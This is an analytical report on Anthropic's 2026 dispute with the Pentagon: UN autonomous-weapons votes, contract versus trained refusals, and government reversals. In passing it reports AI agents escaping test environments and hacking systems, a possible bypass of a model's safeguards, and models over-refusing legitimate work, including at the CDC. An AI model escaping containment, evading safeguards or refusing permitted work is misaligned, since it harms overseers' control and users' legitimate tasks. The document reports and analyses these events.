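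It is unclear whether any ally received one. Rosen wrote soon after the Pentagon's formal notice and described what might happen. Governments seldom reveal what runs on their classified systems, so allies could have had these problems, or solved them, without telling anyone. Their public silence is therefore weak evidence that the designation did them no harm.

The effects on American forces are easier to see. A Marine Corps colonel said on 20 March that the service would not use Claude in the Maven Smart System, the military's AI platform for analysing battlefield data, according to Janes' *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. Constantin (2026), *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, reported that 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI workload had moved away from Anthropic by September. This probably weakened any case for an allied protest.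 Armed forces that fight alongside the Americans want software that works with American systems, so they gain less from defending Claude as the Pentagon moves away from it.

Rosen also argues that the dispute hurt America's reputation. Chinese state-affiliated commentators have cited it as proof that American AI is unstable, and countries choosing between American and Chinese technology may notice how quickly Washington turned on a supplier. She concludes that China may be the only clear winner. That is hard to verify, and the administration does not seem to have worried much about this kind of damage, since three months later it cut US allies off from Anthropic's best models.

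Her argument only partly supported Anthropic. She pointed out that the Pentagon could have ended the contract or invited new bids, but she also argued that a company's contract terms cannot substitute for proper rules on military AI. An ally that agreed with her would focus on writing those rules.

### What governments want on autonomous weapons

Governments began voting on autonomous weapons at the United Nations more than two years before the Anthropic dispute, so the votes show their positions on these weapons rather than their reactions to the dispute. In December 2023, the General Assembly passed its first resolution on the subject. Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against it and 11 states abstained, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). The United States had supported it in committee.

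Later resolutions passed by similarly large majorities. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) passed by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and its *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) passed by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. In autumn 2026, 163 states voted in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Anthropic's refusal and punishment came between the last two votes and made no visible difference, though support was already so wide that it had little room to grow. The resolutions are not binding. The 2025 text asked negotiators to finish drafting the elements of a possible agreement, with a view to future negotiations.

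The United States had hardened its position on military AI before Anthropic refused any government demand. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes votes on two related resolutions in a UN General Assembly committee in November 2025. The first, which called for international efforts to address the opportunities and risks of military AI, passed by 166 to 5, with the United States, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia against. The United States had voted for a similar text a year earlier, but this time its delegation warned of "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. The United States also opposed the second resolution, on AI in the command of nuclear weapons, which passed by 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions.

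By February 2026 the administration had already voted with Russia and North Korea against nearly all of its allies on military AI. Those allies' disapproval of how it treated one company was unlikely to make it back down.

The next chance for binding rules came in Geneva in November 2026, at a conference on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts certain kinds of arms. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding agreement and more than 70 ready to negotiate, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations. Belgium was the only NATO member among the seven, and New Zealand the only Five Eyes country. Most of the governments with the closest military ties to Washington did not sponsor the proposal,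 though countries can support a treaty without sponsoring it.

The United States instead proposed five more years of work on non-binding rules. In a paper for the conference, it argued that governments could adopt and update such rules faster than a treaty as the technology changed, and that a treaty would bind only the countries that ratified it, leaving different armies under different laws. It also said that autonomous functions, used properly, can reduce the risk to civilians. That is a serious argument against a blanket ban, because a weapon that aims more accurately than a person may kill fewer bystanders. It is a weaker answer to Amodei, who objected to the reliability of today's models.

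The conference decides by consensus, so any country can block an agreement. Delegates agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker text to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel.

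Even a binding treaty would have helped Anthropic only indirectly, because the Pentagon would not have had to obey it unless the United States joined. But it could have made the weapons limit look less like one company's preference. It could also have reduced the foreign market for fully autonomous weapons, and with it the pressure on other developers to help build them.

The European Union could have acted without American consent, but its AI Act excludes defence entirely, as Constantin noted in the September article. The law therefore does not ban European companies or armies from the military uses Anthropic refused.

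### Why allies had limited reason to defend the company

The surveillance limit protects only Americans. Rosen points out that neither Anthropic's agreement nor OpenAI's prohibits mass surveillance of foreigners. Such surveillance has worried allied governments since 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, revealed how much data US agencies were collecting. A Pentagon agency could in principle have used Claude to search the phone records of millions of Germans without crossing Anthropic's limit. A German minister who defended that limit would be defending Americans' privacy without gaining any protection for Germans.

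Anthropic could attract more foreign support by extending the limit to citizens of allied countries. But the Pentagon's agencies routinely collect intelligence abroad, so the company would be asking for a much larger concession.

Allies gain more from the weapons limit, because the United States would mostly use fully autonomous weapons abroad, where a mistake could kill allied soldiers or civilians. But many allied governments rely on American forces, intelligence and equipment for their own defence. A minister who protested about Anthropic might put that support at risk, and is unlikely to do so for a foreign software supplier.

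Canada, Japan, Australia or members of the European Union may have objected in private, as allies often do. Private objections could matter to diplomats, but they would add little political pressure at home, because American voters would never hear about them and members of Congress could not easily use them against the administration.

European officials also have complaints about Anthropic. In December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission could investigate those failures and still consistently believe that a developer should be free to refuse military work. But European leaders would find it harder to defend Anthropic as a responsible company while their own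 regulator was investigating whether the company could control its models.

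## Does it help that the refusals were narrow?

During the talks Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions on military use of Claude, and by February 2026 it was refusing only two things. But the government treated this narrow refusal more harshly than it had treated broader ones.

### What a short list gains

A short list of refusals is easy to defend in public. Anyone can understand a refusal to help with mass surveillance of Americans or with weapons that choose their own targets, and most people polled already disliked both uses. A company with twenty restrictions would have to defend the least popular one, because its opponents would focus on it.

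A short list of refusals also lets the company present itself as a willing supplier. Anthropic wrote that only "a narrow set of cases" worried it, that its Pentagon contracts had never included either of the uses it refused, and that it had never objected to any particular military operation. The letter that Senator Markey's office (2026) released on 27 February contrasted these "narrow limits" with the Pentagon's threats to cancel the contract, designate the company and compel it to comply.

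Officials' own statements made the refusal look even narrower. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in a post quoted by DW that the military had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The Pentagon therefore appeared to be threatening a company over uses it said it did not want. On the day of the deadline, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that his company and most of the field shared Anthropic's red lines, according to OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026). Judge Lin made a related point about proportion in March, writing that if officials were worried about the chain of command, the department "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

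In the formula for when officials gain from punishing a company, a narrow refusal mainly lowers V, the value to them of making the company comply. In the earlier example, V was 40, and officials gained if the chance of a public row was below 0.4. If narrowness cuts V to 10, that threshold falls only to 0.25, because D, the value of warning other companies, is still 20. If officials want to teach suppliers never to set conditions, punishing a company that sets two conditions serves that purpose as well as punishing one that sets twenty.

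### How narrow were the two limits?

Emil Michael told Pirate Wires (2026) that when he took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025, he found a much longer list of restrictions: "25 pages of terms and conditions", including a ban on using Claude to plan missile or bomb strikes. Anthropic's general usage policy, which Breaking Defense quotes, also barred customers from designing weapons or tracking people for "battlefield management applications". Military customers had looser terms, and Anthropic gave up most of the remaining restrictions, so the refusal that ended the negotiation covered much less than the 25 pages it started from.

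His account does help explain why officials did not see Anthropic as a reasonable company making two modest requests. They had spent three months arguing over exceptions, and Michael came to believe that Anthropic was leaking the two most frightening issues to the press to recruit OpenAI's researchers and win over consumers who disliked Trump. But he is not a neutral witness. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) reports that his financial disclosures show he held stock in xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors.

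A limit can also be briefly worded and still cover a lot. Heather Roff, who led the drafting of the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI, said in WBUR's *Why the Pentagon wants AI without guardrails* that the line between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons is unclear. If "fully autonomous" means a system that launches itself and decides to go to war, she knows of no military that has one, and Anthropic's limit forbids nothing that anyone wants. But the Pentagon's definition covers any weapon that can select and engage a target without human intervention. Roff says such weapons already exist, such as munitions that recognise a target after launch and attack it.

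The Pentagon also wants more autonomous weapons. Michael said that the dispute over them followed a debate about Golden Dome, a planned missile defence programme that would put American weapons in space. He wanted "a reliable, steady partner" as the military gave more autonomy to swarms of drones and underwater vehicles, according to The Republic. A limit that affects few programmes in 2026 could affect many a few years later, even if Anthropic doesn't change it.

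By Michael's own account, Anthropic agreed to an exception for stopping a drone swarm that attacks a base at night, and it was open to automated missile defence. But to be workable, such exceptions needed a distinction between defensive and offensive weapons, and Michael told Amodei in an email quoted by The Next Web that the military does not make one.

### The objection from democratic authority

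Officials objected mainly to a supplier setting any conditions at all. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that Hegseth told Amodei he would not let any company dictate how the Pentagon makes operational decisions or object to individual uses. Michael wrote in a memorandum, quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, that the contract terms would give Anthropic "an operational veto". On this view, forbidding only two uses helps little, because a supplier with the right to forbid them could later forbid more. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines".

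The case starts with voters. Michael told reporters in February that Congress writes bills, the president signs them and agencies write the regulations, and that it is "not democratic" for a company to add policies of its own. Americans who think the military goes too far can vote for a different president, but they can't vote on who runs Anthropic. This would be true even if the company's rules were wise and popular. If the country lost a war because of those rules, voters would hold the president responsible, while the executives who wrote them would answer only to shareholders and directors.

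Michael also argued that the law already governs both uses. He pointed to surveillance laws that had "been run through the democratic process" and to years of Pentagon rules on autonomy. If those rules are too weak, Congress can strengthen them for every supplier at once.

Michael's most practical argument is that commanders must be able to depend on their equipment. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that in December Michael asked Amodei to imagine hypersonic missiles heading for the United States that Claude could help stop, and that Amodei's answer outraged him. Michael says there would be 90 seconds to act, and that Anthropic's leaders told him to call them whenever he needed an exception. Anthropic calls this "patently false". Whichever account is right, Michael has a point that he cannot foresee every exception a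 department of three million people will need.

The Semafor journalist Reed Albergotti raised the same problem months before the Pentagon dispute became public. In *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (2025), he observes that an agency that has bought Microsoft Office can count weapons in Excel as freely as it counts pencils. According to Semafor, the military similarly thinks it should decide how to use an AI model, just as it does with any weapon it buys.

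The objection gets stronger when there are several suppliers. Suppose the Pentagon builds a targeting system from five companies' products, and each company forbids two uses that the others allow. The system might be unavailable for ten uses, even though each company could honestly call its own list narrow.

### Replies to the objection

Anthropic's best reply is that a seller may decline to sell. It refused to supply Claude for two purposes, which is different from stopping the Pentagon from pursuing them with another company's model. Calling the refusal a veto would be fair if no other company could supply a model. In February this was partly true, because the military used only Claude for its most sensitive work. "The problem for these guys is they are that good," a defence official told Axios. But Owen Daniels of Georgetown University points out in PBS News' *AP report* that Google, Meta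 and xAI had already been willing to accept all lawful uses, which he thought limited Anthropic's bargaining power. A refusal seriously inconveniences a customer who can change suppliers, especially during a war, but it does not veto the customer's plans.

The second reply is that the law has gaps. Amodei told Michael in their emails that American law permits some domestic surveillance, so a contract for "all lawful uses" would permit it too. In a February interview that WBUR replayed, he gave the example of cameras that record every conversation in public places. Recording them is legal, but until recently no government could have analyzed all the recordings. AI could transcribe them and map who belongs to the opposition.

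Michael's answer was that AI companies themselves buy databases and scrape the internet. This is a fair complaint about double standards, but an AI company cannot arrest anybody. The state also has a large say in what counts as lawful. IHRB's *Anthropic’s line in the sand* notes that in armed conflict a country may decide this for itself and apply the law differently in different circumstances. Still, gaps in the law are mainly a reason for Congress to act. They explain why Anthropic wanted the limits, but its right to decline a sale does not depend on those gaps.

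Amodei also presented the limits as a manufacturer's advice about its product. In an email of 15 January, he wrote that they came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave" and not from second-guessing the military. This argument works well for the weapons limit, because nobody thinks a crane maker undermines democracy by stating how much its crane can lift.

It works less well for the surveillance limit. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than a user intended, but its main concern was what a government could do with a tool that worked as intended. That is a political judgement, so Michael's argument about elected officials applies more strongly to the surveillance limit than to the weapons limit, even though the public defends the surveillance limit more firmly.

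The concern about dependability is harder to answer. Anthropic cannot switch off a model the Pentagon has installed, but an officer may still be unsure whether a planned use would break the contract. Amodei responded by repeatedly offering to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Swingle's prediction of new red lines has less support, because Anthropic's list of red lines had been getting shorter during the negotiations.

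### What happened after broader refusals?

Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, used AI to pick out objects in drone video. Google worked on it until thousands of its employees protested and some resigned. In 2018 the company said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. Those restrictions went well beyond Anthropic's two limits. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* describes the Anthropic dispute as a return of the tensions over Maven.

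The government did not designate Google a risk or tell contractors to avoid it, although Trump was president then too. In 2019 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told senators that Google's work in China indirectly helped the Chinese military. Trump repeated the charge on Twitter, then met Google's chief executive and said the executive was committed to the American military. The Pentagon continued with other suppliers, and its reliance on drone surveillance has grown since, according to PBS News. Claude later became a component of Palantir's Maven Smart System.

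In February 2025 Google removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its principles, and that December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil with a version of Google's Gemini model. Michael said in February 2026 that he hoped Anthropic would drop its restrictions and keep working with the military, as Google had. But Google returned to military work without any punishment comparable to Anthropic's. The drawback for officials is that this took about seven years, and Hegseth believed that moving too slowly was the greater danger.

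Anthropic's limits on police work were also broader than the two it later defended at the Pentagon. In September 2025 two senior officials complained to Albergotti that the company had turned down requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement. Its policy prohibited domestic surveillance, which restricted how the FBI, the Secret Service, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement could use Claude. The policy did not say what counted as domestic surveillance in police work, and the officials suspected Anthropic of enforcing it selectively for political reasons. OpenAI's policy prohibited only "unauthorized monitoring", which implied that authorised monitoring was acceptable.

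The limits caused real difficulty, because in some cases Claude was the only leading model that contractors could use for top secret work. Albergotti reported growing hostility inside the administration, but no penalty. He thought the quality of Anthropic's models was protecting the company, but warned that its politics could eventually hurt its government business.

| Case | What the company refused | Public support | Official response |
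|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | Project Maven, then AI for weapons in general | Strong among staff, otherwise unclear | Criticism, and a move to other suppliers |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Surveillance work for federal law enforcement, loosely defined | Unclear | Anonymous complaints, no reported penalty |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Two named uses | More support than opposition in most polls | Government-wide ban, two designations and an order to contractors |
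| OpenAI, 2026 | Three named uses, but only within "all lawful purposes" | Some users left in protest at the deal | A Pentagon agreement |

Four cases are too few to isolate the effect of narrowness. The Pentagon depended far more on Claude in 2026 than it had on Google in 2018, and different officials were in charge. But the harshest response followed one of the narrowest refusals. OpenAI listed more red lines than Anthropic but still got a contract, because it accepted that the law would set the boundary. This fits the officials' claim that they were defending a principle.

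Google also differed from Anthropic in that it left Maven, so nobody could accuse it of holding a veto over the project. Anthropic's refusal was narrow enough for it to stay inside classified systems, where its conditions still applied to users. Hegseth found this arrangement intolerable. A company that refuses everything loses more business than one that refuses two uses, but it may irritate the government less.

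Publicity is another likely explanation. Anthropic applied its 2025 limits quietly through contractors, while in 2026 its chief executive publicly rejected an ultimatum. Keeping its refusals narrow probably helped Anthropic more after the punishment than before it. Altman could say he shared the company's two red lines, but he would have found it much harder to defend a general ban on military work.

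### Contract limits and trained refusals

Developers can limit a model's use through a contract, or they can train the model to refuse. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic did both for its two limits. But according to the undisputed facts in Lin's ruling, the military limits existed only in the contract. The government version of Claude has a monitoring tool that gives each request a risk score, but the tool cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

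A contract limit can be narrow because people who know the facts apply it. An analyst might ask Claude which of 10,000 phones were regularly in the same building at night. This is ordinary intelligence work if the phones belong to soldiers in a foreign army, but it may be mass surveillance if they belong to Americans. The analyst knows whose phones they are, but the model may be given only numbers and coordinates. Training the model to refuse such requests would block legitimate work, and training it to accept the analyst's description would stop only people who honestly described an improper request.

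Even rare mistakes add up. If staff send a model 200,000 legitimate requests a day and it wrongly refuses one in a thousand, it will block 200 tasks a day that nobody meant to forbid. These figures are invented, but Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 show that the problem is real. Lin found no sign that the agency thought Anthropic had introduced the restrictions maliciously or even carelessly, or that the agency was unhappy with how the company resolved the problem. Unlike a public health agency, though, a military unit under attack can't wait for a fix.

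Michael objected to this kind of restriction after the designation. Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s ‘Soul’ Creates a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes him saying on CNBC that the military could not accept a company whose different policy preference was "baked into the model through its constitution". The government's lawyers later told Lin they feared Anthropic would secretly alter a model to reflect "its moral and policy judgments". The D.C. Circuit's majority also relied on Claude's built-in restrictions when it upheld the other designation.

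The Pentagon has some protection against this. It tests each new version of Claude with prompts that imitate real tasks, which should reveal any refusal that occurs often but are less likely to reveal one that occurs only in unusual circumstances. Every large language model has this problem, including those of Anthropic's competitors.

A developer that wants its refusal to stay narrow is therefore better off putting it in the contract and telling the customer about any refusals left in the model. But a contract relies on the customer's honesty. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude, so it might never have learned of a breach. A refusal trained into the model would work without the company watching, but it would give officials a better argument that the product might fail when they need it.

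### Would the public support wider refusals?

The March polls covered what companies should be allowed to forbid, but not whether a model should decline a lawful order on its own judgement, so the evidence is indirect.

Public support for companies may fall as their refusals get broader. Companies had more support in ITIF's poll, which mentioned surveillance and autonomous weapons, than in YouGov's, which asked about restricting military use in general. But other differences in wording could explain the gap. In the Change Research poll, far more people wanted the company to decide than wanted the military to have any technology it considered important, so many Americans might accept a longer list of restrictions if the company wrote it.

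A model that refuses on its own would probably have less public support than a company that refuses. In the later polls, large majorities did not trust AI to make ethical decisions and wanted it kept under human control. Some respondents may fear an AI that kills without permission much more than one that declines to help. But the people who praised Anthropic for keeping humans in charge of weapons could easily object to software overruling an officer.

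Wider refusals of this kind would also undermine Amodei's case against autonomous weapons. He argued that today's models lack the judgement to decide whom to attack, and it would be awkward to claim that they have enough to decide which lawful orders to obey. Anthropic could reply that wrongly refusing is usually safer than wrongly obeying, since a human can still do the job another way, but no human could do so in Michael's missile example, with 90 seconds left.

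## Did the political cost change what the government did?

The government dropped or softened several of its measures against Anthropic between March and December 2026, but public disapproval does not clearly explain any of these changes. Civilian agencies resumed using Claude after a judge blocked the ban. The White House became friendlier once Anthropic had a new model that officials wanted. The Pentagon, which had started the dispute, confirmed its designation of the company in June and had stopped using Claude by early October, a month before the congressional elections.

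| Date in 2026 | What the government did | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | Civilian agencies restored access to Claude | Judge Lin's injunction took effect on 2 April |
| 17 April | White House officials discussed working with Anthropic | Anthropic announced its Mythos model on 7 April |
| 3 June | The Pentagon confirmed the Section 4713 designation | On 19 May a senator had challenged the government's reasons, but two of the three appeals judges had sounded doubtful about Anthropic's case |
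| 5 June | Trump told security agencies to use several AI suppliers | The Pentagon was still replacing Claude |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models | Amazon had reported a possible way round one model's safeguards |
| 1 July | The two models returned | Anthropic's engineers had met officials, and members of both parties had demanded an explanation |
| By 5 October | The Pentagon stopped using Claude | The appeals court had upheld the designation on 25 September |

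### Why civilian agencies took Claude back

Agencies obeyed Trump's order thoroughly. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude the day after his post. The agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons sent Anthropic stop-work orders. The General Services Administration (GSA) kept Claude off its platform for all of March, even though in poll after poll, more people sided with the company than with the Pentagon.

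Lin issued her injunction on 26 March but delayed its effect until 2 April, according to the law firm Kilpatrick's *Anthropic Granted Preliminary Injunction by Federal Court Regarding “Supply Chain Risk” Designation*. Agencies then acted within days. In its statement, GSA said it was restoring Claude "pursuant to" the injunction and gave no other reason. By 6 April federal workers were learning that they could log in again (Swift 2026, *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction*).

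The Pentagon is a useful comparison because it faced the same public opinion but a different legal situation. The appeals court in Washington left the Section 4713 designation in force, and the Pentagon kept removing Claude. If voters' disapproval had worried the administration, it would probably have softened both measures at least a little. The comparison is imperfect because the Pentagon's leaders, unlike officials at NASA or the Treasury, had themselves quarrelled with Anthropic.

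Some agencies may also have complied more quickly because they wanted to use Claude. The order blocking the ban didn't require anyone to use Anthropic's models, but GSA announced that it would offer them in its own chat tool and in its services for outside users. Wanting to use Claude had not been enough to make agencies defy the president in March.

### What changed when Mythos appeared

On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations its Mythos model to find and fix security holes in software. It had briefed senior officials at several agencies before letting outsiders use the model, and it offered to help national security agencies secure critical software for free. On 17 April Amodei and senior White House officials held talks about working together, which the court record describes as "productive and constructive". Lin also cites news reports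 that the White House budget office was writing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

The injunction had taken effect only five days before the announcement, but blocking a ban could not make White House officials discuss a partnership. The National Security Agency is the clearest case, because it belongs to the Pentagon. On 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation, so no judge was pushing the agency towards Anthropic. The agency presumably wanted a model that was unusually good at finding weaknesses in code.

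Using Mythos for defensive security also let officials avoid the original argument over whether a supplier could forbid the use of its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons, because the work involved neither.

Lin offers another explanation, one that doesn't require officials to have changed their minds. She thought the government had been negotiating quietly with Anthropic since the winter while preparing to punish it publicly, and that officials would plausibly have made a deal once the punishment was over. If so, the April talks resumed the earlier negotiations. Not every official adopted the friendlier tone, and Hegseth called Amodei an "ideological lunatic" in the Senate on 30 April.

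### The Pentagon keeps its designation

Anthropic had asked the Pentagon to reconsider the Section 4713 designation, but on 3 June officials reaffirmed it, according to Foretek (2026) in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*. MLex's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* reports that the government then urged the appeals court to decide the case. Officials could easily have withdrawn the designation on technical grounds when Anthropic asked, without admitting that Hegseth had been wrong.

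By then the March polls were more than two months old, and Senator Kelly had publicly pressed Michael on why troops were still using software from a supposed saboteur. Neither seems to have changed the decision. Officials had little to lose by keeping the designation if they expected to win in court, and they had good reason for confidence because two of the three appeals judges had sounded doubtful about Anthropic's case on 19 May.

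The military's dependence on Claude gave Anthropic some time but no lasting protection. The model was part of the Maven Smart System, which was helping to choose and rank targets in Iran, according to Washington Post reporting cited in McNamee's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. On 17 March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in an interview that it would take more than a month even to begin moving those operations to another model (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). Any replacement had to pass security reviews before it could run on a classified system. According to Scientific American, each model also makes its own kinds of mistakes, so staff who know Claude's have to learn those of its replacement.

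All this slowed the Pentagon's move off Anthropic but did not stop it. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that most of the classified work had moved by September and that Maven had switched months earlier. The Pentagon had meant to finish by the end of August. A Korean article relaying the BBC, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), puts the end of the Pentagon's use of Claude in early October and attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained the model.

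Officials say the military lost nothing by replacing Claude. Michael claimed that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Both men had reasons to say so, since Michael had led the fight with Anthropic and Palantir makes Maven. One unnamed official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. But that official blamed the Pentagon's platform, which could not run AI agents or connect to an inbox, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models.

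If the replacements really are as good, punishing Anthropic did the government less direct harm than it seemed to in March, and the Pentagon has even less reason to reverse its decision.

### A general rule for suppliers

Two days after the Pentagon confirmed the designation, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It criticizes "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and gives the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to change their purchasing rules so they can quickly adopt the best models from several companies. It does not mention Anthropic, but it addresses the problems officials said Anthropic had caused.

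The memorandum requires agencies to prevent companies from blocking their use of an AI system that their staff depend on for missions. Companies also may not disable or degrade the system, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. If a supplier has "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with these policies, agencies must end its contracts and subcontracts as far as the law allows. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year when national security requires it, but must report each exception to two of the president's assistants within 30 days.

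It is unclear how this applies to a limit like Anthropic's. Suppose a developer gives an intelligence agency a model that the developer cannot switch off, under a contract that forbids using the model to search purchased records of Americans' movements. On a narrow reading, the developer has done nothing wrong, because it cannot technically stop the search. On a broad reading, the clause itself prevents a use, because the developer could sue the agency or refuse to renew the contract. The memorandum does not contain the phrase "any lawful use", so a contracting officer could defend either reading. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) advises suppliers that the policies will probably become contract requirements.

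This was partly milder than what Trump did in February, because it covers only national security work rather than every agency and relies mainly on ending contracts, which Anthropic accepts the government may do. But it would be harder to challenge. A company that lost its contracts under a general rule, with no insults from the president, would struggle to prove the retaliation that Lin found in Anthropic's case. Officials may have learned from the lawsuit to be more careful about how they punish a supplier.

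There is little sign that the government was trying to satisfy the public. The memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" but does not restrict the legal purchase and analysis of Americans' data. Two-thirds of likely voters had told Data for Progress that the government should not force companies to help analyse citizens' data. A president worried about those voters could have restricted this analysis without mentioning Anthropic or admitting a mistake.

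Michael drew a similar lesson in September. He said relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the Pentagon's dispute with its maker, because another company might take the lead at any time. Having several suppliers also makes it easier for the government to punish one as a warning to the rest.

### The June export order

On 12 June the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic had released Fable, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, to the public that week. The order was aimed at foreign access but essentially forced both models offline for everyone, according to *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026). The department told Anthropic it was using powers over technology that might reach a foreign military or spy agency, but gave the public no explanation.

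The order looked like another punishment for the refusal, and it may partly have been one. It applied only to Anthropic's model, although OpenAI also had one with strong hacking abilities. But a security concern may also explain the order. Amazon had warned the government that its researchers might have found a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic believed the warning had triggered the order, although it disputed how serious the problem was.

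An earlier episode also suggests that the government's motive was security. Officials had worried about a South Korean telecommunications company that Anthropic had given access to Mythos, and had considered export controls, but they held off when Anthropic withdrew the access. If they had been looking for a pretext, they would probably have gone ahead. Later in the year, OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, according to Lawfare's October analysis, so Anthropic was not the only developer under pressure.

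Anthropic's two models became available again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. No court had required this, so it is the most likely example of the government retreating under political pressure. On 18 June four members of the House had written to the commerce secretary to ask what risk justified the order and whether other companies should expect the same. Two of them, Jay Obernolte of California and Scott Franklin of Florida, were Republicans. In March no Republican on the House Financial Services Committee had voted for Sam Liccardo's ban on retaliation. Republicans can more easily object to an unexplained order that unsettles the whole industry than defend a company that has refused the military.

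But Anthropic's engineers were meeting officials that same week, so a technical fix could explain the models' return just as well. The terms on which the department lifted the controls would help show which explanation is right. If Anthropic first fixed the weakness Amazon had reported, officials got what they wanted and did not really back down. If the models came back unchanged, pressure from Congress and customers is a more likely explanation.

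Even then, the pressure would have come largely from people who had lost, or feared losing, a product they used. This protection depends on the model's usefulness rather than on public approval of the refusal, so a company with a less useful model could not count on it.

### Prevention, limitation and reversal

Public support did not prevent the punishment, and some officials may have welcomed the publicity. On 16 February, eleven days before the designation, Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) quoted a source who said that senior defence officials had "embraced the opportunity to pick a public fight" with the company. If this single anonymous account is right, the officials expected to gain from a public dispute that was supposed to deter them. They may have thought most voters would side with the military, or cared only about the voters who would.

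The record is better on limiting the government's actions, but legal pressure accounts for most of that. The scope of Hegseth's order to contractors narrowed within a week, probably because he had no authority for it. The government then confirmed the narrower scope to Lin, which Kilpatrick calls a critical concession, but it did so while defending itself in court. The threat to use the Defense Production Act is the only one that officials abandoned without a judge's involvement, and nobody outside the government knows why.

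Civilian agencies reversed course, but the Pentagon did not. When Lin struck down the Section 3252 designation in August, Axios's *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* quoted an Anthropic spokesperson as saying the company still wanted to work "productively with the government". Within about a week, the Pentagon told the appeals court that her ruling did not affect the other designation because the two rested on different laws and procedures, according to the filing quoted in MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still pending in late November.

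Timing is a rough test of the explanations. If officials had feared voters, they would probably have become more accommodating as the November elections approached, but the Pentagon finished removing Claude in the last weeks of the campaign. On the ban and the two designations, officials gave way where they lost in court and held firm where they won, as expected if court orders mattered most. Court orders cannot explain the talks about Mythos, where the government's need for the product fits best.

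Public opinion could still have influenced officials in ways outsiders can't see. Perhaps they discussed something harsher in April and dropped it after seeing a poll. Emails or meeting notes that mention voters, or an unsigned draft order, would be good evidence of that. Records of the 3 June decision would be especially useful, because officials had a free choice then. Democratic committee chairs will be able to request those records from January.

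### What customers, employees and industry did

The public's most visible response was to push Claude to the top of Apple's app chart. Neither that ranking nor reports of people deleting ChatGPT show how many people signed up for Claude or how long they stayed. Anthropic's financial accounts are a better measure of whether the dispute hurt the company.

Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026), which draws on a securities filing, puts the company's revenue at $17 billion for July to September. Revenue grew about 144% in the second quarter and about 47% in the third, which implies roughly $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. Growth was therefore fastest in the second quarter, which was the first full quarter after the designation and included most of the time that Mythos and Fable were offline.

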